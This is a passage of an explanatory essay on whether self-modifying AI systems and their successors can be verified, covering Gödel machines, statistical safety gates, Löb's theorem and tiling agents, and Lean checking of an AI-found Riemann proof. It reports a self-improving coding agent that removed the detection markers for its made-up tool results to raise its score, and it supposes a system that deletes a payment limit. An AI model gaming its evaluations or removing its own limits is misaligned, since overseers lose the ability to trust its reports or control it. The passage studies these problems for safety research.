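A self-modifying system could work in the same way, with its gate acting as the operating system and whatever proposes changes acting as the supplier. It wouldn't matter how clever or ill-intentioned the proposer was, provided the policy expressed what people wanted. Necula and Lee's policies mostly covered memory use, which is easy to define. Gumbau Mezquita, who lists proof-carrying code among the ways to contain an AI, notes that an AI contained this way could not take a safe action if the proof of its safety was too complex for the checker.

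### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the most ambitious design of this kind. The machine can rewrite any of its own code, including the code that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with axioms stored in its own memory. Some describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory from one moment to the next. Others describe what resources computation uses, which inputs count as reward, whatever is known about the environment, and the machine's initial program, including its proof searcher. The axioms also define the machine's *utility*, typically as the total reward it can expect between now and the end of its life.

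While the machine does its ordinary work, the proof searcher tries short programs called proof techniques. These build proofs from a handful of instructions, such as "add an axiom" or "apply this rule to those two lines". The instructions can add only axioms and lines that follow from earlier ones, so a finished proof needs no separate check. Another instruction writes a candidate for the machine's next program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*.

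The machine runs switchprog only after proving that switching now gives higher utility than keeping its current program, which would continue to search for rewrites. Suppose a rewrite would bring an expected reward of 10, but the machine could expect 12 by continuing to search, because it is likely to find a better rewrite. Then it is false that switching now gives higher utility, and a machine with sound axioms will not prove it. Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal because the machine makes it only after proving that no alternative is worth waiting for.

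That optimality is relative to the axioms and to the initial search strategy. Gödel's theorem implies that some useful rewrites may have no proof, and the machine has to ignore them. People often adopt unproved improvements because they have tried them and found that they work, which counts against Schmidhuber's defence that without a proof "humans cannot do much either".

The switch condition also concerns only usefulness as the utility function measures it, so a change can meet the condition and still be unsafe. If the axioms reward the payment program for fast payments and include no penalty for exceeding $100, the machine might prove that it should delete the limit.

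Nobody has made the design practical, and proof search is a large part of the reason. Generating all proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Schmidhuber's searcher improves on this by looking for short programs that write proofs, since a short program can produce a very long proof. He shows that its running time grows no faster than that of the best possible searcher, apart from a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 programs of 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters. Just starting each one, at a billion a second, would take about 40 trillion years. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, called this kind of search theoretically optimal but "not computationally feasible in practice".

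Better theorem provers would shorten the search for a proof, but they wouldn't supply the axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that gains a new tool for running tests. Depending on how developers trained the underlying model, the tool may confuse the agent, even though it seems bound to help. Proving that the tool helps would require axioms about how that model responds to tools, and nobody knows how to write them.

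### Gates that estimate instead of proving

A developer who can't prove that a change is safe might instead use a gate that estimates its safety from experience. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether such a gate can keep allowing changes indefinitely while limiting the risk.

At step n, the system proposes a change to its weights. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the change if it is unsafe, and let the true positive rate, TPRₙ, be the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of all the δₙ to be finite, which bounds the total risk, and the sum of all the TPRₙ to be infinite, so that the gate never stops accepting safe changes.

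A constant error rate cannot keep the total risk below a fixed limit. If the gate accepts 1% of unsafe changes, the chance that at least one of 100 unsafe proposals gets through is 63%, and it approaches certainty as the proposals continue. The risk per step therefore has to shrink. Suppose it is 0.01/n² at step n, which is 1% at the first step, 0.25% at the second and 0.11% at the third. Over infinitely many steps, this adds up to 0.01 × π²/6, or about 0.0164. Even if the system proposes an unsafe change at every step forever, the chance that the gate ever accepts one is at most about 1.64%.

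The difficulty is with the safe changes. The gates in question reduce each change to a few measured features and classify it on that basis. Suppose the features give each change a score, that the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of the same width, and that safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average. The best possible gate accepts every change that scores above some threshold. To reduce the risk it has to raise the threshold, which also shuts out safe changes:

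| Step | Unsafe changes accepted (0.01/n²) | Safe changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.33% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% |
| Sum over all steps, as a number of changes | 0.0164 | about 0.25 |

If the system proposes one safe change at every step forever, the gate will accept an average of 0.25 changes in total. The chance that it never accepts any is about 78%.

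Scrivens proves a general version of this. Under the paper's assumptions, TPRₙ is at most C × δₙ^β, where C depends on how much safe and unsafe changes differ, and β lies between 0 and 1. If δₙ is 0.01/n², this bound shrinks like 1/n^(2β), so its sum over all n is finite when β is greater than ½. Such a β exists if safe and unsafe changes overlap enough in their measured features. The same reasoning works for any risk that shrinks like 1/n^p with p above 1.

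The impossibility argument doesn't cover every case in which the total risk is finite. Scrivens acknowledges that if δₙ shrinks more slowly, for example as 1/(n(ln n)²), the best classifier can in principle meet both conditions. Progress would still be very slow. With a total risk of 1 spread over a million steps, the gate in the example above could accept at most about 87 of a million safe changes, however it divided the risk between steps.

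The theorem also assumes that the features do not perfectly separate safe from unsafe changes, and it may not apply if the possible changes form a finite set. It measures risk per unsafe proposal, so even a gate with a constant error rate could keep the total risk finite if unsafe proposals became rare quickly enough. A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), reports that every classifier gate failed in tests covering 18 configurations and three simulated robot environments. Those tests support the claim that the features of safe and unsafe changes commonly overlap, at least in similar systems.

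As a solution, Scrivens proposes gates that prove safety, and builds a simple one. Suppose a robot's controller keeps at least 10 cm from every obstacle on a fixed list of routes, and someone has proved that the robot's path shifts by at most 5 cm for each unit the controller's weights move. Then any controller less than 2 units from the original is safe on those routes. The gate measures this distance and accepts only controllers below that limit. It never accepts an unsafe change and can keep accepting safe ones indefinitely.

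This meets both conditions, but the result is more limited than it appears. The system can keep changing indefinitely, but the gate accepts only versions within a fixed distance of the first one. To go further, somebody has to verify a new starting point. The conditions also count safe changes whether or not they improve anything. The comparison between the two kinds of gate is uneven, because the proving gate has access to every weight while the classifiers receive only a summary of each change, and the summaries of safe and unsafe changes overlap.

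Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable weights added to it. "Safe" meant only that the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. All 50 random changes that the gate would accept were safe. However, Scrivens only estimated how sensitive the model was to changes, so the gate's guarantee was unproved. The accepted changes also had almost no effect. The worst raised perplexity by about 0.05, when a rise of 16.31 was allowed. Scrivens takes this as evidence that the estimate was tight, but it suggests the estimate was very loose. The paper does give proved bounds for smaller sets of weights, up to 17,408.

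### Agents that rewrite themselves today

Developers of self-modifying agents have mostly given up on proof and rely on test scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built as a practical version of Schmidhuber's idea, is a programming agent that edits its own code. It changes only the software around its language model, such as its tools and working methods, and not the model itself.

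The system keeps an archive that begins with a single agent. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the copy on programming tasks. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

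After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit files more precisely, and to attempt a task several times and pick the best result. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model the system had not used during the run. With that model, the original agent scored 19% and the improved one 59.5%.

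At rounds 4 and 56, ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents. A rule accepting only higher-scoring versions at each step would have discarded both, along with the line that led to the best result. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent could build only on the latest version, a single bad change made later improvements harder. The system progressed partly by keeping bad versions, which is tolerable when a bad version does no more harm than failing a few programming tasks.

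The scores did not measure safety. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes made to raise a benchmark score could introduce vulnerabilities, and that misalignment could grow over successive generations if the benchmark does not detect it. They found no harmful behaviour in their agents, which they ran in isolated environments with strict time limits. The agents also could not edit the archive or the process for selecting parents.

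Sakana AI, which took part in the work, described a failure that shows why this separation matters. In a side experiment, the researchers scored agents on how rarely they made up the results of tools they had not used. In some cases, an agent raised its score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these made-up results.

Even an honest run of good scores is weak evidence about an evolving system. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a sequence of programs in which developers test each program on one more input than the last. Each program passes all its tests but fails on the next input. Real agents are unlikely to follow this pattern by accident, but a perfect record on a growing benchmark doesn't rule it out.

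Later systems use the same basic method and score higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists several of them, including one that reached 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot. These scores come from different language models and samples of tasks, so they don't show how much of the gain is due to better self-modification. One of the listed systems, AIDE², keeps a rewrite only after it passes a hidden evaluation. This makes it harder for an agent to tune itself to the test, but the evaluation still only estimates how well the rewrite performs.

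### When a company and its AI build the next model

Self-modification in the broad sense includes an AI system helping people build its successor. Yampolskiy called this mix of human and AI work *indirect* recursive self-improvement. In 2015 this mostly meant programmers using better software tools. AI systems now do enough of the work to affect the pace of AI development.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying the pace of AI development at the AI company Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about four-fifths of the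 present speed-up to help from AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may not extend to messier work. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers.

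Even with full access, it can be hard to tell when such a process has reached a level that calls for more caution. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

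Faster progress also makes safety assessments go out of date sooner. If models now improve as much in one year as they used to in two, then by the end of a three-month assessment, the assessed model is behind by about what used to be six months of progress. A company could avoid this by holding each new model until it is approved, but the faster models improved, the more progress the company would give up by waiting.

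## Whether a system can prove its successor trustworthy

If an AI must prove that a new version of itself will behave well before adopting it, the proof is easiest when the good behaviour follows from a line or two of the new version's code. It is harder when the new version is more intelligent than the old one and will make its own decisions. The old version must then approve it without knowing what it will do, so it has to trust the new version's reasoning in general. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, limits how far any system can prove that such trust is justified.

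### Approving a successor without predicting it

The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations and concluded from this that it would play effectively to win. The wiki article *Vingean reflection*, last edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2016, uses this example to introduce how an agent can judge another agent's design without knowing the other's exact future actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) explains that a self-improving agent needs this kind of reasoning because, if it could predict in detail what a smarter successor would do, it would already be as smart as the successor.

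*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies a simple design for such an agent. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a *suggester*, a clever component that is not fully trusted. The suggester may propose another action, with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, and the default otherwise.

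Suppose the payment company uses an agent of this kind to invest its spare cash. The owner requires only that the company never miss a bill. By default, the agent leaves the cash in the bank, which we assume is always safe. It makes an investment only if it has a proof that the investment will never cause a missed bill.

Now the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor that has the same design and a better suggester. The agent might argue that the successor will always either leave the cash in the bank, which is safe, or make an investment that it has proved safe, so the company will never miss a bill.

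The last step assumes that whatever the successor proves is true. A person who trusts the successor's rules of proof can accept this without proof, but the agent has to prove it. If the successor uses the same rules as the agent, the agent has to prove that its own rules never lead to a false conclusion.

The agent could skip this step if a line of code guaranteed the result, as with the $100 limit. But no one-line test can guarantee that an investment won't lead to a missed bill, because that depends on years of later events, including the successor's own decisions.

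### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Let T be the formal system in which the agent writes its proofs. We assume that T includes basic arithmetic and that a computer can list T's axioms. "T ⊢ φ" means that T proves the statement φ. Proofs are text, and a computer stores text as numbers, so T's statements about numbers can describe T's own proofs. One such statement is "T has a proof of φ", which logicians write as □φ.

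Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, concerns consistency. A system is inconsistent if it proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1, in which case it proves every statement. The theorem states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

If T is consistent, then T ⊬ ¬□(0 = 1).

Martin Löb's theorem, from 1955, generalises this:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

The formula □φ → φ means "if the proof system T has a proof of φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this formula only for those φ that it can already prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system cannot verify its own reliability on a statement unless it can already prove that statement.

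Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let U be T with the added axiom that φ is false. U proves that T has no proof of φ, because U also proves □φ → φ and has the axiom that φ is false. U also proves that if T has no proof of φ, then U is consistent, because any contradiction in U would give T a proof of φ. So U proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. The added axiom therefore contradicts the axioms of T, so T proves φ.

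### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this theorem to self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Agents "tile" if each can approve a successor of the same kind, just as identical tiles can be repeated across a floor indefinitely.

To fully trust a successor that uses the same formal system T, an agent would need T to prove □φ → φ (if T proves φ, then φ is true) for every statement φ. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every statement, including "putting all the cash into lottery tickets will never cause a missed bill", so the agent could prove any investment safe. The same problem arises if the successor uses a stronger system, because that system includes all of T's proofs and trusting it would mean trusting T. An agent can therefore fully trust only a successor whose formal system is weaker than its own.

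Three generations are enough to show the effect. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. T₁ is T₀ plus every statement of the form "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", and T₂ is T₁ plus the corresponding statements about T₁.

| Generation | Formal system | Successor it can fully trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₂ | One that uses T₁ |
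| 2 | T₁ | One that uses T₀ |
| 3 | T₀ (ZFC) | None that uses T₀ |

Fallenstein and Soares start from T₇, which allows seven rewrites. A developer could start from T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but the number of rewrites would still be finite. The agents stay good at ordinary mathematics, since even T₀ covers nearly all of it. But once the rewrites run out, the agent can't approve a successor, so self-improvement would stop even if the suggester had found an excellent one.

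The obstacle is a limit on what the agent can prove. Someone who believes, without having proved it in ZFC, that ZFC proves only true statements can follow the agent's argument and conclude that agents using ZFC could safely replace one another forever.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent that could trust its successors without limit would run into a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. In the paradox, an agent's goal is to press a button at some point, no matter when. Each day it can press the button or leave everything, including its own code, unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, tomorrow it will either press the button or find a proof that it will press it later. Since the button gets pressed eventually in both cases, the agent concludes that it can safely wait. The same argument works every day, so the agent never presses the button.

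An agent that uses ZFC cannot complete this argument, because it cannot prove that tomorrow's proofs will be right, so it presses the button today. The obstacle that blocks good rewrites also prevents this mistake, and it is hard to get around the obstacle without bringing the mistake back. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which gets around the obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs, suffers from the paradox in almost the same form.

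### Ways to keep the chain going

A single event would refute the owner's requirement, but not the button goal. If the company ever missed a bill, it would miss it on a particular day, and a formal system with a computable model of the company could prove this by calculation. If that system had also proved that the company never misses a bill, the system would be inconsistent. So a consistent system never proves a false statement of this kind, and the agent only needs to know that its successor's system is consistent.

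A weaker demand is that an agent prove its successor right about every claim that a single event could refute. Fallenstein and Soares describe an infinite sequence of formal systems that prove only true statements, in which each system proves this about the next. Agents that used these systems in turn could go on approving successors forever. Fallenstein and Soares also show how to put claims about an agent's total future reward into the required form, provided that later rewards count for less. The claim "somebody will eventually press the button" does not have this form, since no single day without a press refutes it.

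Another approach, *parametric polymorphism*, lets every generation use the same formal system. The system contains a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. If the system proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than 0, a rule allows it to conclude that the statement is also true of κ − 1. Suppose each agent has to show only that the company won't miss a bill for κ days. Because tomorrow's agent will act only on a proof covering κ days, the rule lets today's agent rely on κ − 1 of those days. Adding today brings the total back to κ.

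The chain does not run down, because κ is never given a value. An outsider can show that the system's theorems hold whatever κ is, and so conclude that the company never misses a bill. The agents themselves can prove this only up to κ. *Vingean Reflection*, an essay on open problems, reports that parametric polymorphism avoids both the obstacle and the procrastination paradox. It describes the remaining dissatisfaction with such solutions as poorly articulated, but names one concern, an agent's trust in its own reasoning as part of the natural world.

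Real agents have limited time, so they can consider only proofs below some length. Andrew Critch proved in 2016 that a version of Löb's theorem still applies to such agents. Suppose T proves, for every large enough number k, that φ(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, T then proves φ(k) itself for every large enough k. Critch also used this result to show that programs with limited computing power can cooperate after reading each other's code, each doing so because it finds a proof that the other will.

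*Working through a small tiling result* suggests that attempts at tiling fail because the agent looks for one proof of fixed length that all future proofs, however long, are trustworthy. It proposes proving instead that the agent can establish trust in each successor as it arrives.

Other proposals change the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a predicate for statements that an agent may rationally assert, and the agent affirms its own theorems as assertible instead of true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that never hold contradictory beliefs but do not always know whether they know something, and Löb's theorem cannot be derived in their logic. An agent that avoids the theorem still needs grounds for approving a successor, and its beliefs may be false even if they are consistent.

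Engineers can avoid the difficulty by keeping the proof checker outside the part of the system that changes. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a programming language built as a tower of levels. The bottom level runs the user's program, and the level above holds the rules for running it. The program may change those rules, but a gate between the levels accepts a change only with a proof that the change satisfies a stated policy. The program may also change the policy, but only through the gate one level higher.

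In one demonstration, a program changes what happens when a number stands where a function should be, so that the expression (2 3 4) produces 24. The gate accepts the change because existing calculations keep their results. For example, (+ 1 2) still produces 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The proofs are written in Lean, software in which a small program that never changes checks every step. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here because the system does not have to prove that its own rules of proof are reliable. People need other grounds for trusting those rules.

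### Trust that does not rest on proof

The agent described so far needs a proof before it can install a successor. MIRI considers it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends the assumption as the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time. Deep Blue's programmers had no proof that it would beat Kasparov. People also make plans that depend on their own future judgement without proving that it will be sound.

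*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because both start from assumed probabilities.

An agent that settles for high confidence rather than proof may avoid the Löbian obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. One participant in the online discussion *seeking collaborators* lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions seemed less suspicious.

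*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a detailed account of such confidence. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day. Each probability is treated as a price. At 0.70, a trader can pay 70 cents for a ticket that will be worth $1 if the statement is true. A logical inductor must set its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

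Self-trust follows from this requirement. Suppose the inductor kept pricing statements at 0.70, conditional on its pricing them at 0.90 next week. A trader could repeatedly buy now and sell next week for unlimited profit. The inductor must therefore come to give a statement a probability of about 0.90 or higher, conditional on its later self giving it at least 0.90. This trust is approximate and falls short of certainty, so it does not lead to a proof of every statement.

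The guarantee holds only in the long run, and nothing limits how long that takes. Demski and colleagues point out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantee also covers only beliefs about whether statements are true, and an agent with accurate beliefs can still have bad goals. Confidence in one's own later beliefs also doesn't automatically extend to a different system. Demski plans to study that case, according to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the research training programme MATS. He would use one inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent progress in AI, and he aims to find out when one should trust the other.

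### Agents with no reason to change themselves

Actions need separate treatment. Demski and colleagues define trust as a preference, in which an agent trusts its later self if it would not choose to modify it when it could. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, taking the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in.

Suppose the investment agent could fix today how it will respond to an offer that may arrive tomorrow. The proof assumes that the result depends only on the response, not on whether the agent fixed it in advance, so fixing a response is no better than freely giving the same one tomorrow. If today's agent also expects tomorrow's agent to choose the best response by the same standard, it cannot gain by fixing one today. It therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it has not predicted its choice.

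The other assumptions are demanding. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and must not force further modifications. The agent also has to know how good tomorrow's choice will be, or overestimate it, without knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call their results mathematical sketches.

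Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the agent may misjudge the value of its future choice by some amount ε. The conclusion weakens by the same amount, so no self-modification looks better by more than ε. Demski's January 2026 *understanding trust project update* describes a further paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. *Understanding Trust* treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions whose effects are certain, whereas in *Communication & Trust* every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

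Even without these restrictions, such a theorem would show only that the agent has no incentive to change. If the owner had given the investment agent the wrong requirement, the agent would have no incentive to correct it.

### What a long series of successors costs

A small risk at each handover adds up over a long series, as it does with gates that estimate safety. To keep the total risk at 1% over a million handovers, each one could carry a risk of only about one in 100 million.

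Proofs also leave some doubt, but much of it is the same doubt at every step. If there is a 1% chance that the proof checker has a fatal flaw, that flaw still adds only 1% to the risk after a million handovers, whereas estimating how each new design will behave adds a new doubt every time. This advantage is limited to what the proofs cover. Fallenstein and Soares think self-improving systems will probably use some form of formal logic whenever they need very high confidence in a property of a future version's code.

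Small errors can also add up even when every handover looks acceptable. Suppose each payment program approves any successor whose limit is within 1% of its own. The limit could rise from $100 to about $270 after 100 handovers, and to more than $14,000 after 500. Comparing every successor with the original limit would prevent this, but it requires an original standard precise enough to compare with.

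Experience can correct some mistakes but may be a poor guide to later generations. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied programming agents that edit their own code and found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. A test of one successor could similarly miss a flaw that appears only in its descendants. Demski and colleagues add that an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any time it has seen only some of the consequences. A company can recover from a bad successor if it keeps the old version, retains the power to restore it, and notices the problem in time.

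## Checking what nobody understands

People could not follow all of a superintelligence's reasoning, much as the investment agent could not follow all of a cleverer successor's. But predicting what a system will do, understanding why it does it, and checking whether a result meets a requirement are three different abilities. People often conflate them when they argue that a superintelligence could not be verified because its reasoning would be too hard to follow.

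### Finding an answer and checking it

Each ability can exist without the others. Deep Blue's programmers understood how it chose its moves but could not predict them. A clerk who has watched a payment program for a year may predict that it pays suppliers on Fridays without knowing why. If a stranger claims that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can check by multiplying, without knowing how the stranger found the factors.

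Proofs work the same way. Suppose a proof has 1,000 lines, with ten plausible choices for each. Finding it means searching among 10^1000 candidates, but checking it only requires comparing 1,000 lines with the rules. Checking takes accuracy but no insight, so a small program can do it.

Checking an answer is this easy only when it comes with a certificate, meaning evidence that can be checked. The two factors prove that 8,051 is not prime, and one bad input proves that a payment program breaks its limit. Nobody knows how to write a short certificate for every program that keeps to its limit, and a plan for investing the company's cash may come with no certificate.

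### A weak verifier and a strong prover

In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a prover with unlimited power. The verifier doesn't trust the prover, and it chooses its questions at random so that the prover can't prepare for them.

For example, a payment program might take two yes-or-no inputs, x and y, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and break the $100 limit only when both are 1. The formula x × y then equals 1 for the pair that breaks the limit and 0 for the others, so its total over the four possible pairs is 1. A dishonest prover claims that the total is 0, which would mean that no pair breaks the limit.

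The verifier could try all four inputs, but that would not work for a program with 300. Instead it uses the fact that the formula also accepts numbers other than 0 and 1. It divides each result by 101 and keeps only the remainder, so every number lies between 0 and 100.

1. The verifier asks for the total over both values of y, written as a formula in x. The correct answer is x. But x adds up to 1 over its two values, which would expose the lie, so the prover sends something false, such as the constant 0.
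2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. The prover is now committed to a total of 0 when x is 5, although the true total is 5.
3. The verifier asks for the formula in y when x is 5. The correct answer is 5y, which would again expose the lie, so the prover sends 0.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 7, and works out x × y for itself. The result is 35 instead of 0, so it rejects the claim.

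In each round, the false formula and the true one describe different straight lines, so they agree for at most one of the 101 values. The prover's overall chance of escaping detection is therefore at most about 2%, whatever it sends.

With 300 inputs, the exchange takes 300 rounds. The verifier checks one short formula per round and evaluates the full formula once. Replacing 101 with a much larger prime makes the chance of missing a false claim negligible. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found this method around 1990. Adi Shamir soon extended it to every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes.

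Gumbau Mezquita uses problems from this class to argue that even a single finite system can be too hard to verify. These problems may well be too hard for a person working alone, but a weak verifier can check the answers with help from a strong enough prover.

In the worst case, the prover must add up 2^300 values, which no physical computer can do, however intelligent its software. The verifier also needs the formula, which means an exact description of the system and of what counts as a violation. So a verifier's weakness need not be an obstacle, but the amount of computation and the lack of a specification still are.

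### A proof 17 million lines long

Mathematics provides the best real test of whether people can check what they don't understand. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on one line. If true, it limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it only as code for the proof assistant Lean. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts its size at about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with no comments. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and nobody else could explain it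 either.

The next day the communities around Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct. They applied four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out on 12 November in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

The first is that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean, since Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis. The release also proves a generalised version for related functions, called Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the statements for this version were new in the release, so somebody had to read them. All the statements together take up only twenty-odd lines.

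Next, the code has to compile, which means Lean must process all of it without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof file. Compiling can require a large machine. When Buzzard examined an earlier Anthropic proof, of Fermat's Last Theorem, its 13 million lines exhausted his computer's memory, and he finished on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

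The code also has to prove the statement that people vetted. Someone could redefine a key term in a library to make a theorem with a familiar name trivial. The community therefore wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

Finally, the proof must not exploit a bug in Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks each step. This had already happened in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, and the false proof exploited this. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. nanoda did check the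 part that the kernel missed, but that version had an unrelated bug that let the proof through.

Lawrence Paulson, a pioneer of proof assistants, writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no independent checker that has caught an error a kernel let through. De Moura's defence is that the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. The developer of nanoda had also fixed the second bug before anyone reported the first, so an up-to-date copy would probably have rejected the proof. This supports using several checkers, though less strongly than if one of them had caught the error.

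The community checked the Riemann proof with Lean's kernel and several other checkers written in different programming languages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports an independent run at the University of Waterloo. In that run, the kernel accepted all 175,187 files, and nanoda, another checker, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend.

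Maier notes that some planned runs over the full exported proof were still going on the morning of 22 November, after the certification. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It proves the same statements, and by the next day six kernels had accepted it. The original proof was therefore far longer than necessary, but people had still been able to check it.

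### What mathematicians still want

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that AI companies put technical validity above accountability, clarity and understanding. It adds that nobody can reasonably claim to be responsible for such a document, or be fully certain that it is correct.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, makes a related point in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that Lean has checked, but considers this an appeal to authority. To know a theorem is true, he would have to study the proof and convince himself. He draws on an account of proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who accepts nothing unless compelled. Lean automates the sceptic's part, but he thinks its certificate cannot replace a human one.

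These are good reasons to want an explanation, but not much reason to doubt the result. Most mathematicians already accept many long proofs on the authority of the few people who have read them, and those readers make mistakes. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft, but within about eight hours of the posting, several people had written to Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find.

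Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the checks on Alpöge's proof, told NPR that he is more confident in it than in any other proof he has encountered, although nobody understands it. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) quotes the remark.

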